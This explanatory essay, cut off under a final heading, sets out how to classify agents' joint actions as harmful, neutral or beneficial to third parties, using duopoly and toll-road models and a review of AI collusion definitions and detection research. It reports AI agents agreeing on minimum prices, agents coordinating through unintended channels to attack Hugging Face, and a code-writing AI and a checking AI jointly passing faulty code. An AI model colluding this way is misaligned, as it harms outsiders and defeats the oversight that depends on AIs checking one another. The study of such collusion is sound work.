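# Classifying the joint actions of agents as harmful, neutral or beneficial to third parties

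## Why cooperation among agents can harm, help or leave third parties unaffected

When agents coordinate, they often affect people outside the arrangement. Two shops that agree to raise their prices make their customers pay more. Two neighbours who clear snow from the pavement help everyone who walks past, and two colleagues who swap desks don't affect anyone else. Economists and competition lawyers have long had to distinguish such cases, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face the same task with software agents. A ban on all coordination would stop the snow-clearing as well as the price-fixing. The alternative is to classify joint actions as harmful, neutral or beneficial according to their effect on outsiders.

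### The basic concepts

An agent is anything that chooses among possible actions and has preferences about the result, such as a person, a firm, a government or a program that sets prices. Game theory, a branch of mathematics and economics, studies agents whose results depend on each other's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, these agents may produce outcomes that none of them intended.

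A joint action is the combination of actions that all the interacting agents take in one period. If two petrol stations on the only road through a town each post a price every morning, their joint action on a given morning is the pair of prices, say 1.70 and 1.72 euros a litre. A third party is anyone other than the coordinating agents whose welfare the joint action can affect. The drivers who fill up are third parties, and a station in the next town may be one too. When the first two stations raise their prices, drivers pay more but the other station wins customers, so a single joint action can hurt some third parties and help others.

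A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Driving on the right is an example, because when everyone else keeps right, nobody does better by moving to the left. An equilibrium can still be bad for the agents in it. Two competing gas stations may both earn very little at low prices, yet each would earn even less if it alone charged more.

The stations also play a repeated game, in which the same agents face the same choice many times and can see what happened before. Repetition lets each station base tomorrow's price on the other's price today, so it can keep its price high for as long as the other does.

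Consumer surplus is the most buyers would be willing to pay minus what they actually pay. A driver who would pay 80 euros for a full tank but pays 60 has a surplus of 20 euros, and the market's consumer surplus is the sum over all buyers. A price rise reduces it because some drivers pay more for the same petrol and others stop buying petrol that they valued above the old price.

### Two sellers and their buyers

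A duopoly, a market with two sellers, is enough to quantify the conflict between agents and outsiders. The figures below are derived from assumed demand and costs and do not describe a real market.

Two sellers of the same good have no costs and choose how much to sell, q1 and q2. The price is 1 − q1 − q2. Seller 1 therefore earns q1(1 − q1 − q2), and for any given q2 it earns most by choosing q1 = (1 − q2)/2. The same holds for seller 2, with q1 and q2 swapped. Both conditions hold only when each sells 1/3, which is the Nash equilibrium. The price is then 1/3 and each seller earns 1/9. Buyers' willingness to pay falls in a straight line from 1 to the price, so consumer surplus is the area of a triangle, (q1 + q2)²/2, which is 2/9, or about 0.222.

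If the sellers coordinate, they earn the most together by selling 1/4 each, or 1/2 in total. The price rises to 1/2, each seller earns 1/8 instead of 1/9, and consumer surplus falls to 1/8. The sellers together gain 2/72, while the buyers lose 7/72, three and a half times as much.

The agreement is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. If seller 2 sells 1/4 as agreed, seller 1 does best by selling 3/8, which earns it 9/64 (about 0.141) instead of 0.125, so in a single round each seller would cheat. In a repeated game, each seller can threaten to go back to selling 1/3 forever if the other cheats. This threat is enough to sustain the agreement if both sellers value a payoff in the next period at least 9/17 (about 0.53) as much as the same payoff today.

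### The same gain with different effects on outsiders

One cannot tell from the agents' own gains how their cooperation affects everyone else, as two variations on the duopoly show (both are again derivations).

In one variation each seller also rents a warehouse at a fixed charge per period, and the two agree to share one, which saves each of them 1/72. A fixed charge has no bearing on how much it pays to sell, so each still sells 1/3, the price stays at 1/3 and consumer surplus stays at 2/9. The sellers have cooperated and the buyers cannot tell. (The landlord who loses a tenant can, which is a reminder that "no effect" always means no effect on some stated group.)

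In the other variation, the agents own the two halves of a toll road. A traveller must pay both tolls, t1 and t2, and the number of trips is 1 − t1 − t2. Owner 1 earns t1(1 − t1 − t2), which is the duopolist's formula with tolls in place of quantities, so the owners' results are identical to the duopolists'. Each owner charges 1/3 and earns 1/9 when they act separately, and charges 1/4 and earns 1/8 when they act together. Unlike the duopolists' customers, the travellers benefit from coordination, because the price of the whole journey falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and their surplus rises from 1/18 (0.056) to 1/8 (0.125).

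| What the two agents agree on | Gain to each agent | Change in surplus of buyers or travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Selling less | 1/72 | −7/72 (−0.097) |
| Sharing a warehouse | 1/72 | 0 |
| Lowering both tolls | 1/72 | +5/72 (+0.069) |

In both the duopoly and the toll road, an agent acting alone ignores the harm it does to the other agent, but the two cases differ in how the same action affects third parties. A seller who brings more goods to market lowers the price that the other seller gets, which benefits buyers. A toll owner who charges more drives away the other owner's customers, and the higher toll also hurts travellers. When the agents coordinate, they take the harm to each other into account and do less of what causes it. This hurts third parties who benefited from the action, such as the buyers, and helps those who were harmed by it, such as the travellers.

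### Exclusion and collusion

People who are enthusiastic about cooperation tend to overlook its effects on third parties. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research to help people and machines cooperate better. It defines cooperating agents as those that look for ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition does not cover anyone else's welfare, and the paper discusses the consequences in a chapter on the possible downsides of its own programme.

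Better cooperation among some agents may harm those it excludes. For example, cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and reputation systems make it easier for criminals to deal with one another. Interest groups practise rent seeking, working together to move value from the rest of society to themselves without producing more. Greater cohesion within one country can put its rivals at risk.

Dafoe and colleagues define collusion as cooperation that undermines competition from which society benefits. Competition rewards effort, reveals private information and moves resources to where they do most good, and society loses these benefits when agents agree not to compete. For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues note, productive societies forbid a good deal of cooperation, such as firms coordinating on prices, students sharing answers during an examination and journal reviewers asking authors to pay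 for a favourable report. The students who share answers may all gain marks, but they harm honest candidates and anyone who later relies on the grades.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large, widespread increases in the ability to cooperate tend to raise overall welfare. Their main argument is that the first-order effect of cooperation is by definition good for the cooperators, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect, and that across society the benefit will often outweigh the harm. They add that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, and that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in biological and cultural history.

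The second-order effect can be larger than the first-order effect. In the duopoly, the first-order effect is a gain of 2/72 and the second-order effect is a loss of 7/72. The hypothesis is more plausible if the ability to cooperate really is "widely spread". If the buyers could organise as easily as the sellers, they could pay the sellers the 2/72 gained from coordinating, get the old quantities back, and still be 5/72 better off than under the agreement. Real buyers usually cannot do this because they are many and scattered. The hypothesis is therefore about what happens when nearly everyone gets better at cooperating, and it gives little guidance on a particular agreement between particular agents. Dafoe and colleagues treat the balance of the two effects as an open question.

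### Cooperation where people do not want it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists three basic ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, when agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, which it defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

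The definition of collusion here is deliberately loose. In classic accounts, collusion is secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, usually in breach of a law, a rule or an ethical standard. Several of these elements are difficult to apply to software. It is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends to collude, and existing law may not cover what it does. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not, may also be hard to draw when programs exchange information in forms quite unlike human speech.

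Sellers in a duopoly have reasons to compete, and they profit by overcoming them. In the boldest extension, Hammond and colleagues also count cases in which the agents had no reason to compete because their interests were complementary, so long as the agents are "jointly misaligned", meaning that what suits all of them is not what people want from them. Suppose a company has one AI system write code and another check it, and both score well whenever the code passes. Neither system loses anything by passing faulty code, but whoever relied on the check is harmed. This matters in practice because many proposals for making AI safe depend on systems that test or oversee each other and do not cooperate. The comparison with a Nash equilibrium, which worked for the duopoly, fails in such cases. Passing everything is already an equilibrium for the two systems, so measuring harm as a fall from the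 equilibrium would show none.

Markets remain the standard case of cooperation that harms third parties. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. The margins are good evidence that drivers paid more. They are weaker evidence of the mechanism, although one would expect a larger rise in two-station markets if each program was adapting to the other.

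Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which the AI developer put three to eight of its agents into a pricing game as rival sellers. All had the same wholesale cost, and each was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Matching alone would not prove harm, since sellers with equal costs also end up at equal prices when they compete hard. Buyers lose when the matched price is well above cost, and an agreed minimum helps keep it there.

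In another of Anthropic's tests, cooperation among agents probably benefits outsiders. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. The group running on the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working alone with about a quarter of the computing budget found 21. About half of the 266 were in parts of the code that the solitary agents had not been told to search, and within the core code the two methods did about equally well for the effort spent. Coverage is the stronger argument for coordination, since only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. If the maintainers fix the flaws the agents find, everyone who uses the software will be safer, including people who had no part in the search.

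Much the same ability can harm third parties. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents coordinated through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. These agents also pooled their findings, and some used exploits that others had posted. Anderson concludes that developers want agents to deliver the benefits of coordination without starting to collude in secret, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve this.

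### Is collusion only cooperation that someone dislikes?

Calling cooperation "unwanted" leaves open who doesn't want it. So does "undesired cooperation", the phrase used in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a page on the research it hopes to fund. A sceptic may conclude that the word "collusion" reflects only the speaker's attitude. From the sellers' point of view, an agreement to sell less solves a coordination problem. When a monitoring program reports a misbehaving agent to a human supervisor, the program and the supervisor are also cooperating, and the agent they shut down loses. If rival AI companies agreed to slow down the training of new models, their pact would have the same structure as an agreement among manufacturers to limit output, but people who fear the technology would welcome it.

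One option is to define collusion by secrecy. This definition covers many harmful cases, because people who expect others to object tend to hide what they are doing. But it also covers colleagues who secretly collect money for a leaving present, and it leaves out sellers who keep prices high by watching a public board.

The sceptic is right that nothing in the structure of cooperation distinguishes the harmful kind. The duopolists and the toll owners face the same payoffs, make the same gain and could reach their agreements equally secretly. But whether cooperation harms or helps third parties does not depend on anyone's attitude to it. The buyers in the duopoly lose 7/72 whether or not anyone disapproves, and the travellers gain 5/72 even if the toll owners' cooperation outrages them.

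A welfare test uses a third-party welfare function, w, which gives each joint action a number for how well third parties fare under it. The test compares that number with what it would have been without the agreement. People who disagree about a case can then find out whether they have different third parties in mind, different ideas of what would have happened without the agreement, or different estimates of the same quantity. Someone who applies the test can also find that their initial judgment was wrong, which could never happen if "harmful" only meant that they disliked the joint action.

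The test separates the question of who loses, and how much, from the question of whether they have a right to complain. It still requires value judgements, because someone has to decide whether to count the losses of the shut-down agent, or those of a shopkeeper whose competitor has taken good advice from a friend. A finding of harm also does not settle what to do, since most societies let people harm their business rivals by offering something better.

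The need for such a test has recently come up in work on pricing algorithms. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) train simulated sellers under a penalty for reacting to a rival's past departures from cooperation. In their closing discussion, they note that some joint actions may be cooperative yet neutral for welfare, while others appear cooperative but harm third parties, and that a designer could penalise only the harmful ones. They leave the designer to work out which ones are harmful. Their two categories also omit cooperation that benefits third parties, such as that of the toll owners, which a careless penalty would break up at the travellers' expense.

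## Defining what is sorted and what the classes are

Classifying a joint action takes a third-party welfare function w, a baseline, and a decision about how small an effect must be to count as no effect. The baseline enters as a number, w0, which is the value of w in the situation chosen for comparison. The neutral band enters as a number ε (epsilon), which is zero or larger. Write a for a joint action and w(a) for third parties' welfare under it. Then a is

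- harmful if w(a) < w0 − ε,
- beneficial if w(a) > w0 + ε,
- neutral if w(a) lies between w0 − ε and w0 + ε, limits included.

Since w(a) is a single number, every joint action falls into exactly one class. An analyst with only a rough estimate of w(a) may also need the label "undetermined" for actions they cannot classify.

This rule does not depend on the agents' own payoffs or on whether they coordinated. It applies to every combination of actions, including accidental ones. "Harmful" is therefore a broader term than "collusive". Calling a harmful joint action collusion also requires showing that the agents coordinated and that they gained from it.

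With ε = 0, the rule only requires knowing whether third parties fare better or worse than at the baseline, not by how much. A positive ε requires a scale for measuring how far their welfare is from the baseline.

### Nine joint actions of the two sellers

In this example, each seller in the duopoly above can choose only 1/4 (its quantity under the agreement), 1/3 (its quantity at the Nash equilibrium) or 3/8 (its quantity when it cheats on the agreement). Consumer surplus is Q²/2, where Q is the total quantity. For now, the baseline is the Nash equilibrium, so w0 is 2/9, or about 0.222, and ε is 0. The table shows consumer surplus and the resulting class for each pair of choices. Its values are derived, like the other figures for the sellers in this section.

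| | Seller 2 sells 1/4 | Seller 2 sells 1/3 | Seller 2 sells 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 sells 1/4 | 0.125, harmful | 0.170, harmful | 0.195, harmful |
| Seller 1 sells 1/3 | 0.170, harmful | 0.222, neutral | 0.251, beneficial |
| Seller 1 sells 3/8 | 0.195, harmful | 0.251, beneficial | 0.281, beneficial |

Five of the nine joint actions are harmful, one is neutral and three are beneficial. These counts depend on which quantities the agents can choose from, so they are not evidence that harm is more common than benefit.

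Only pairs that add up to exactly 2/3 leave the buyers' surplus unchanged, so the table has a single neutral cell. If the sellers could choose any quantities, one extra crate would move a neutral pair into another class. A positive ε fixes this by treating small effects as neutral. With ε = 0.03, the pairs of 1/4 with 3/8 and of 1/3 with 3/8 become neutral, because their effects on surplus are −0.027 and +0.029. The table would then contain three harmful, five neutral and one beneficial joint action. The right size of ε depends on how precisely one can measure the effect and on what losses people are prepared to disregard.

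Only one of the five harmful cells is the agreement itself. If seller 1 sells 1/4 while seller 2 sells 1/3, the buyers' surplus falls to 0.170, but seller 1 earns 0.104, less than the 0.111 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium. Seller 1 could be selling less because of a flood in its storeroom, for example. The joint action is still harmful, because the buyers lose whether or not anyone planned it.

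### Why a single agent's action has no class of its own

Selling 1/3 is part of a harmful joint action when the other seller sells 1/4, a neutral one when the other also sells 1/3, and a beneficial one when the other sells 3/8. This is because the classes compare the buyers' surplus with its baseline level, and that surplus depends only on the total sold.

Selling 1/4 is no exception. Every joint action in the table that contains it is harmful, but only because the table stops at 3/8. If the other seller chose 1/2, the total would be 3/4 and the buyers would be better off than at the baseline.

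An individual action can be classified on its own only if every joint action that includes it falls into the same class. For example, a factory that dumps enough poison into a river to kill all the fish harms the anglers whatever the factory upstream does. But when an effect depends on a total, a market price or a majority vote, one agent's contribution rarely determines the class.

This limits what one can learn by monitoring agents one at a time. Someone who saw only that seller 1 had sold 1/3 could not tell whether the buyers had lost, gained or been unaffected. Rules for individual agents can still be useful. In the table, a ban on selling less than 1/3 would remove all five harmful cells and keep the other four. But whoever wrote the ban would first have to work out the effects of all nine pairs. The ban would also forbid some harmless pairs outside the table, such as 1/4 with 5/12,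 which add up to 2/3.

### Why a single period can mislead

Of the nine joint actions, the best for buyers is the one in which both sellers choose 3/8. The price falls to 1/4, consumer surplus rises to 0.281, and each seller earns only 0.094. This is a price war, and it is beneficial if judged by that period alone. But the sellers may be using the threat of a price war to keep prices high the rest of the time.

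Suppose both sellers plan to sell 1/4 each and, if either departs from the plan, to sell 3/8 each in the next period before going back to 1/4. A seller that cheats by selling 3/8 gains 1/64 in that period. In the price war that follows, it earns 3/32 instead of 1/8, a loss of 1/32. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. Cheating is unprofitable if δ × 1/32 is at least 1/64, that is, if δ is at least 1/2.

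The threat must also be credible, so each seller must prefer joining the price war to avoiding it. A seller's best alternative during the war is to sell 5/16, which earns it 1/256 more in that period. But the plan then calls for another period of war, which costs the seller 1/32 in the next period. Joining is better if δ is at least 1/8.

If δ is 1/2 or more, then, neither seller cheats, the price war never happens, and the buyers get 0.125 in every period. The joint action that is best for the buyers when it occurs is what keeps them at the lowest value in the table when it is only a threat. (It is even a slightly stronger deterrent than a permanent return to 1/3, which works only if δ is at least 9/17.)

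The remedy is to classify the whole course of play. Let a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on be the joint actions in successive periods. Discounted third-party welfare is

W = w(a(1)) + δw(a(2)) + δ²w(a(3)) + …

Multiplying W by 1 − δ turns the sum into a weighted average, which one can compare with w0 and ε as before. If the agents take the same joint action in every period, the average equals w for that action.

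Suppose one seller cheats in the first period, perhaps because it doubts the threat. The buyers get 0.195 in that period, 0.281 in the second, during the price war, and 0.125 in every later period. With δ = 0.9 the weighted average is 0.146, so the course of play is harmful although its second period, taken alone, is beneficial. If all periods had equal weight, price wars would have to fill about 62% of them to bring the buyers' average back to 0.222.

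A beneficial joint action can also be mistaken for a harmful one. If the two toll owners close their road for a week to resurface it, travellers lose all their surplus that week but may gain from the better road for years.

Adding up welfare over time requires the numbers that w assigns to be comparable in size, even when ε is 0, because a gain in one period may have to offset a loss in another. The class can also depend on the discount factor. If play starts with five periods of price war and continues with 1/4 each forever, the buyers' average is 0.255 with δ = 0.7, which is beneficial, and 0.189 with δ = 0.9, which is harmful. The class changes at a δ of about 0.82. Sivachandran and Paleja discount third parties' welfare at the same rate as the agents' payoffs. This simplifies the mathematics, but buyers may be more or less patient than the programs that sell to them.

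When chance plays a part, the same strategies can lead to different courses of play, so one can classify the strategies by the expected value of W. Suppose that in one cooperative period out of five, on average, one of the sellers ships 3/8 by mistake and sets off the one-period price war. The sellers are then in a price war a sixth of the time. In the long run the buyers' surplus averages 0.163, well below the baseline, so the strategies are harmful even though they regularly produce periods that benefit the buyers.

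### Definitions based on the agents' gains

Recent formal work on AI agents mostly defines one class, collusion, and groups everything else together. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of collusion for partially observable stochastic games. These are games played over time in which chance can affect what happens and each player may see only part of the situation.

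*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foxabbott and colleagues keep only one element of the usual idea of collusion, mutual benefit at someone else's expense. They leave out secrecy because the harm occurs with or without it, and intention because the definition should not require assuming that artificial systems have intentions.

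The definition compares two joint policies, a baseline π and an alternative π′, each of which specifies a strategy for every player. A player's utility is its expected discounted payoff over the whole game. The definition designates at least two players as colluders and at least one other player as a victim. π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if every colluder has a higher utility under π′ and every victim has a lower one. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria.

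The definition uses payoffs over the whole game, so it can cover agreements that would be missed by looking at one period. Suppose the duopolists take turns, so that in each period one sells 1/2 and the other sells nothing. The buyers get 0.125 every period. Only one seller gains in any given period, since the idle one earns nothing, but over the whole game both earn more than at the Nash equilibrium if δ is above 4/5.

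The victims must be players in the game. In the duopoly the buyers are only a demand curve, so they can count as victims only if the modeller adds them as a player that receives a payoff but makes no decisions. With the buyers added and 1/3 each as the baseline, only one of the nine cells, the agreement at 1/4 each, is weakly collusive under the definition. In the other four harmful cells, at least one seller also loses.

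The agreement is not strongly collusive in the one-period game, because each seller would want to cheat. It becomes strongly collusive in the repeated game if threats like those above make it an equilibrium. Researchers often cannot check whether an agreement is an equilibrium. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied agents built on large language models in a bluffing card game and a game about a shared resource. They tested only for weak collusion, because such agents do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies and checking whether they do would take a separate analysis. Their baseline was how the agents played when nobody offered them a secret tool.

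Without the equilibrium condition, whether a joint action counts as weakly collusive depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a price war in which each seller produces 3/8, even ordinary competition, in which each produces 1/3, is weakly collusive, because both sellers earn more and the buyers get less.

The classification also depends on who is named as a victim. When the toll owners lower their tolls, a railway alongside the road may lose passengers. The toll owners gain and the railway loses, so their policy is weakly collusive against the railway. This holds however much the travellers benefit, because the definition depends only on whether the named victims lose. A welfare function covering both the travellers and the railway would weigh the travellers' gain against the railway's loss.

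### Letting the operator say what is harmful

Rose and colleagues consider this definition unsuitable for their work on language-model agents. They doubt that language models have coherent utilities, and they argue that it does not matter whether they do. Their example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which mattered because it harmed Hugging Face. The coordination left no agent worse off, and it did not obviously leave the agents better off, except in terms of the goals OpenAI had set for the test.

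They also object to sorting agents into colluders and victims, because an agent's role can change during a game. And they think that collusion without explicit or implicit communication is just coordination.

In Rose and colleagues' framework, an agent chooses on its turn between a "socially beneficial" action and a "self-interested" one. The platform operator or another outside party decides which behaviour counts as which. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if all its members have communicated with one another by then and all take the self-interested action. A stricter version also requires that the agents would not have acted this way without the communication. Rose and colleagues do not use the stricter version in their tests, because checking it requires rerunning the same interaction without the messages, which is not always possible.

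An observer cannot directly see the utility of an agent acting in the world. This objection to using utility is weaker in a game with points, where utility is just the expected score. Zeng and Rudzicz use utility in this sense and do not assume that the agents are rational. The objection does not apply to a third-party welfare function, which measures how outsiders fare and requires no assumptions about what the agents want.

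If the operator chooses the labels, the definition leaves out the hardest part of the problem. This works well enough when the operator is a neutral supervisor, but the operator may have a stake in the result. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. According to Sivachandran and Paleja, the department alleged that the software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases across millions of apartments without any explicit agreement. Tenants would be unlikely to accept RealPage's own view of which rents were harmful. An interested party could also propose a biased welfare function, but it would have to name a quantity that other people could then measure and dispute.

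Labelling individual actions is also difficult because no operator could correctly label "sell 1/3" in the table above without knowing what the other seller did. An operator who waits to see both choices can label them correctly, but is then sorting joint actions and needs some rule for doing so.

The communication requirement is easy to meet, because Rose and colleagues count messages that pass through intermediaries and even the observation of other agents' past actions. Two sellers who watch each other's posted prices have communicated by this definition, so nearly all sellers in a repeated game with public prices meet the requirement. It does exclude agents that never observe each other, such as two sellers who happen to buy the same pricing program and raise their prices together, even though their customers lose just as much as if the sellers had communicated.

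If we leave secrecy out of the definition because agents can do harm without it, we seem to have an equally good reason to leave out communication. Knowing whether the agents communicated still helps in assigning blame or choosing a remedy, but communication is an unreliable sign of what they will do. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents, includes tests in which some agents discussed colluding but did not do it, and others in which agents colluded without discussing it.

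### A definition based on welfare and punishment

Sivachandran and Paleja come closest to the partition used here, because they give third parties their own welfare function and do not require them to be players. They formally define a set of strategies as collusive if it meets two conditions. First, discounted third-party welfare must be lower than if the agents always played the one-period Nash equilibrium. Second, the strategies must form a non-trivial "simple penal code", which is roughly an equilibrium in which agents keep to a course of play because any departure triggers a punishment.

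In the text that introduces the definition, they also say that the agents earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, but the formal definition leaves this out. The omission matters if, for example, seller 2 bullies seller 1 into a deal in which seller 1 sells 1/4 and seller 2 sells 1/3. If either seller breaks the deal, a price war follows for one period, in which each sells 3/8. Under the deal, seller 1 earns 0.104 per period, less than the 0.111 it would earn without it. Breaking the deal would gain seller 1 0.007 at once and lose it 0.010 in the next period, so it keeps to the deal if δ is at least 2/3. The buyers get 0.170.

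This is collusion under the formal definition, but not under the accompanying description or the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, since only one seller gains. Whether to call it collusion is debatable, but under the partition the joint action is plainly harmful to the buyers.

The punishment condition excludes harm that doesn't depend on a threat. Sivachandran and Paleja themselves consider that two learning programs might each settle on always charging the monopoly price, whatever the other does. Buyers would lose as much as they would to a cartel, but the formal definition would not count this as collusion because the programs' strategies include no punishment.

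| | Foxabbott and colleagues | Rose and colleagues | Sivachandran and Paleja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A joint policy, relative to another | A group of agents at a given time | A set of strategies and the course of play it produces |
| Possible victims | Players outside the colluding group | Other agents or outsiders, as the operator decides | Third parties covered by w |
| Must the agents gain? | Yes, every colluder | The label assumes that they do; nobody measures it | Yes in the description, no in the formal definition |
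| Must they communicate? | No | Yes, though watching past actions is enough | No, but they must threaten punishment |
| Harm outside the definition | Harm from which fewer than two agents gain | Harm without communication | Harm without threats of punishment |

### What a two-way split hides

All three definitions put neutral and beneficial joint actions in a single leftover class. Rose and colleagues do this explicitly, for simplicity, by treating every non-collusive action as one that leaves nobody worse off. This excludes actions that help some third parties and hurt others, as well as harmful actions that don't benefit the agent.

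With 1/3 each as the baseline, weak collusion picks out one of the nine cells and leaves a remainder of eight, of which four are harmful to the buyers, one is neutral and three are beneficial. The remainder also includes the toll owners' agreement and the shared warehouse, if only the travellers and the buyers count as possible victims. This may not matter to somebody who only wants to punish cartels. But a designer who wants to protect the buyers from all harmful joint actions, or to encourage agents to find agreements like the toll owners', has to sort the remainder again.

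One could also measure degrees instead of assigning classes. *Colosseum* measures collusion by regret, the shortfall from the best result that the agents could have reached by cooperating fully. This separates a slight loss from a serious one, which a yes-or-no definition cannot do. But no joint action can do better than the best possible result, so regret can never show a benefit. The difference w(a) − w0 can, because its sign gives the direction of the effect and its magnitude gives the size. If an analyst reports this number along with the class, readers can see how close a case was to the threshold and reclassify it if they prefer a different ε.

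## Choosing which third parties count and what to compare their welfare with

The sign of w(a) − w0 depends on whose welfare w includes and which situation is used as the baseline for w0. People who agree on every price and quantity can still disagree about either choice, so an analyst should make both before measuring anything.

### Listing the third parties

One way to identify the third parties is to list everything the joint action changes, such as a price, an output or the traffic on a street, and then ask whom each change affects. In a market, the obvious group is the buyers, including people who would have bought at the baseline price but now go without. Sales records do not show these people.

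A rival can be a player in the game without being a party to the agreement. Suppose a third seller joins the duopoly and always sells 1/4. (The figures here, like all those for the sellers and toll owners in this section, are derived.) If the other two act separately, each also sells 1/4, and the price is 1/4. If they coordinate, each sells 3/16 and the price rises to 3/8. Each of the two gains 1/128, the buyers lose 11/128, and the third seller gains 4/128 without changing its output. The effect is therefore −0.086 if w covers only the buyers, +0.031 if it covers only the third seller, and −0.055 if it adds the two together. A competition authority that relies on complaints from rivals may miss such an agreement, because this rival gains more from it than the members do.

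Third parties can include people who don't trade in the market at all. When factories cut output, for example, the people who live next to them get less smoke and fewer lorries. The duopolists' agreement lowers total sales by 1/6 and reduces the buyers' welfare by 7/72. If each unit sold did the residents damage worth more than 7/12, they would gain more from the agreement than the buyers lose. Market data don't include these residents, so an analyst who starts from the data will miss them.

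It helps to record the effect on each group before adding the effects up. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives the example of a new motorway that disproportionately harms one neighbourhood, which a total for the whole city would hide.

Principals, the people or organisations that agents act for, are the hardest to classify as insiders or third parties. If two shops use pricing programs, the programs are the agents and the shop owners are the principals. The owners collect the profits, so they are normally insiders. Counting them as third parties, with the same weight as buyers, would change the classification of the shared warehouse from neutral to beneficial, because the owners save 2/72. The agreement to sell less would remain harmful, but its measured effect would shrink from −7/72 to −5/72.

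In other cases the principal is the victim, like the company whose two AI systems write and approve faulty code. A workable rule is to treat principals as insiders when they share in what the agents gain, and as third parties when the agents can do well at their expense. A principal's role can therefore differ from one joint action to the next, even with the same agents.

### One agreement, three verdicts

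When the sellers agree to sell 1/4 each, the buyers get a surplus of 0.125. The agreement is harmful compared with the Nash equilibrium, where they would get 0.222. It is neutral compared with what they got before if a cartel was already selling the same amount. It is beneficial compared with no trade, which gives them nothing. The table adds two other baselines, discussed below, and two other joint actions. The neutral band is zero throughout.

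| Baseline | w0 | Both sell 1/4 (0.125) | Both sell 1/3 (0.222) | Both sell 3/8 (0.281) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.222 | harmful | neutral | beneficial |
| Existing cartel | 0.125 | neutral | beneficial | beneficial |
| No trade at all | 0 | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| Best feasible outcome (a price of zero) | 0.5 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Buyers' entitlement under a legal price cap of 2/5 | 0.18 | harmful | beneficial | beneficial |

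Philosophers have argued about what to compare a victim's situation with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends a version in which an event is overall harmful for someone if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, which is roughly how things would have gone with as little else changed as possible.

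For a joint action, this does not specify what would have happened instead. Without the agreement, the sellers might have competed, kept to an older agreement or left the market. The first three rows of the table correspond to these possibilities.

Other accounts of harm don't use a counterfactual. Rabenberg's *Harm* discusses historical views, which compare how people fare now with how they fared earlier. It also discusses Shiffrin's view, which involves no comparison and defines harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Shiffrin's view fits markets poorly, because a cartel may take a few cents from each of a million people, too little to clash severely with anyone's will.

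### What the agents would do without coordinating

A Nash baseline keeps the agents' costs, customers and self-interest the same and removes only their coordination, so comparing outcomes with it isolates the effect of coordination. An analyst who knows the agents' payoffs can also calculate this baseline before they act.

The main weakness of the Nash baseline is that the equilibrium may itself be bad for outsiders. If two factories both pour waste into a river because that is the cheapest option for each, they are at a Nash equilibrium. Their pollution then counts as neutral, because the baseline measures the effect of coordinating rather than the effect of the activity.

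A game can also have several Nash equilibria. In one equilibrium of the toll-road game, the owners charge 1/3 each and travellers get a surplus of 0.056. But if one owner charges 1, nobody travels whatever the other does, so the other may as well charge 1 too. Both owners charging 1 is therefore also an equilibrium, with a surplus of zero. An agreement to charge 0.4 each, which gives travellers a surplus of 0.02, is harmful compared with the first equilibrium and beneficial compared with the second.

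An analyst can dismiss the closed road, because an owner never loses by charging less than 1 and sometimes gains. Other cases have several equilibria that this argument can't rule out. If two software companies each want to use whatever file format the other uses, there is one equilibrium where both use an open format and another where both use a closed one. Users may much prefer the open format. Without good evidence of which equilibrium the agents would have reached, one cautious policy is to call a joint action harmful only if third parties fare worse than at every equilibrium, beneficial only if they fare better than at every equilibrium, and undetermined otherwise.

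Repeating the game adds equilibria, including the sellers' agreement. If that agreement were also the baseline, it would be classified as neutral. Sivachandran and Paleja avoid this by using the equilibrium of the one-period game as their baseline.

They also point out that computing a Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-hard in general". PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The duopoly's equilibrium takes two lines of algebra to find, whereas ten sellers who each choose from a hundred prices have 10²⁰ possible joint actions. Not every large game is hard, though, and many markets have enough structure for a shortcut.

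An analyst who cannot calculate the equilibrium can try to observe uncoordinated play instead, as Zeng and Rudzicz did. But the agents may still coordinate, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did with their public board. A baseline recorded while they coordinate could be too low and hide part of the harm.

### When someone else would have done the same harm

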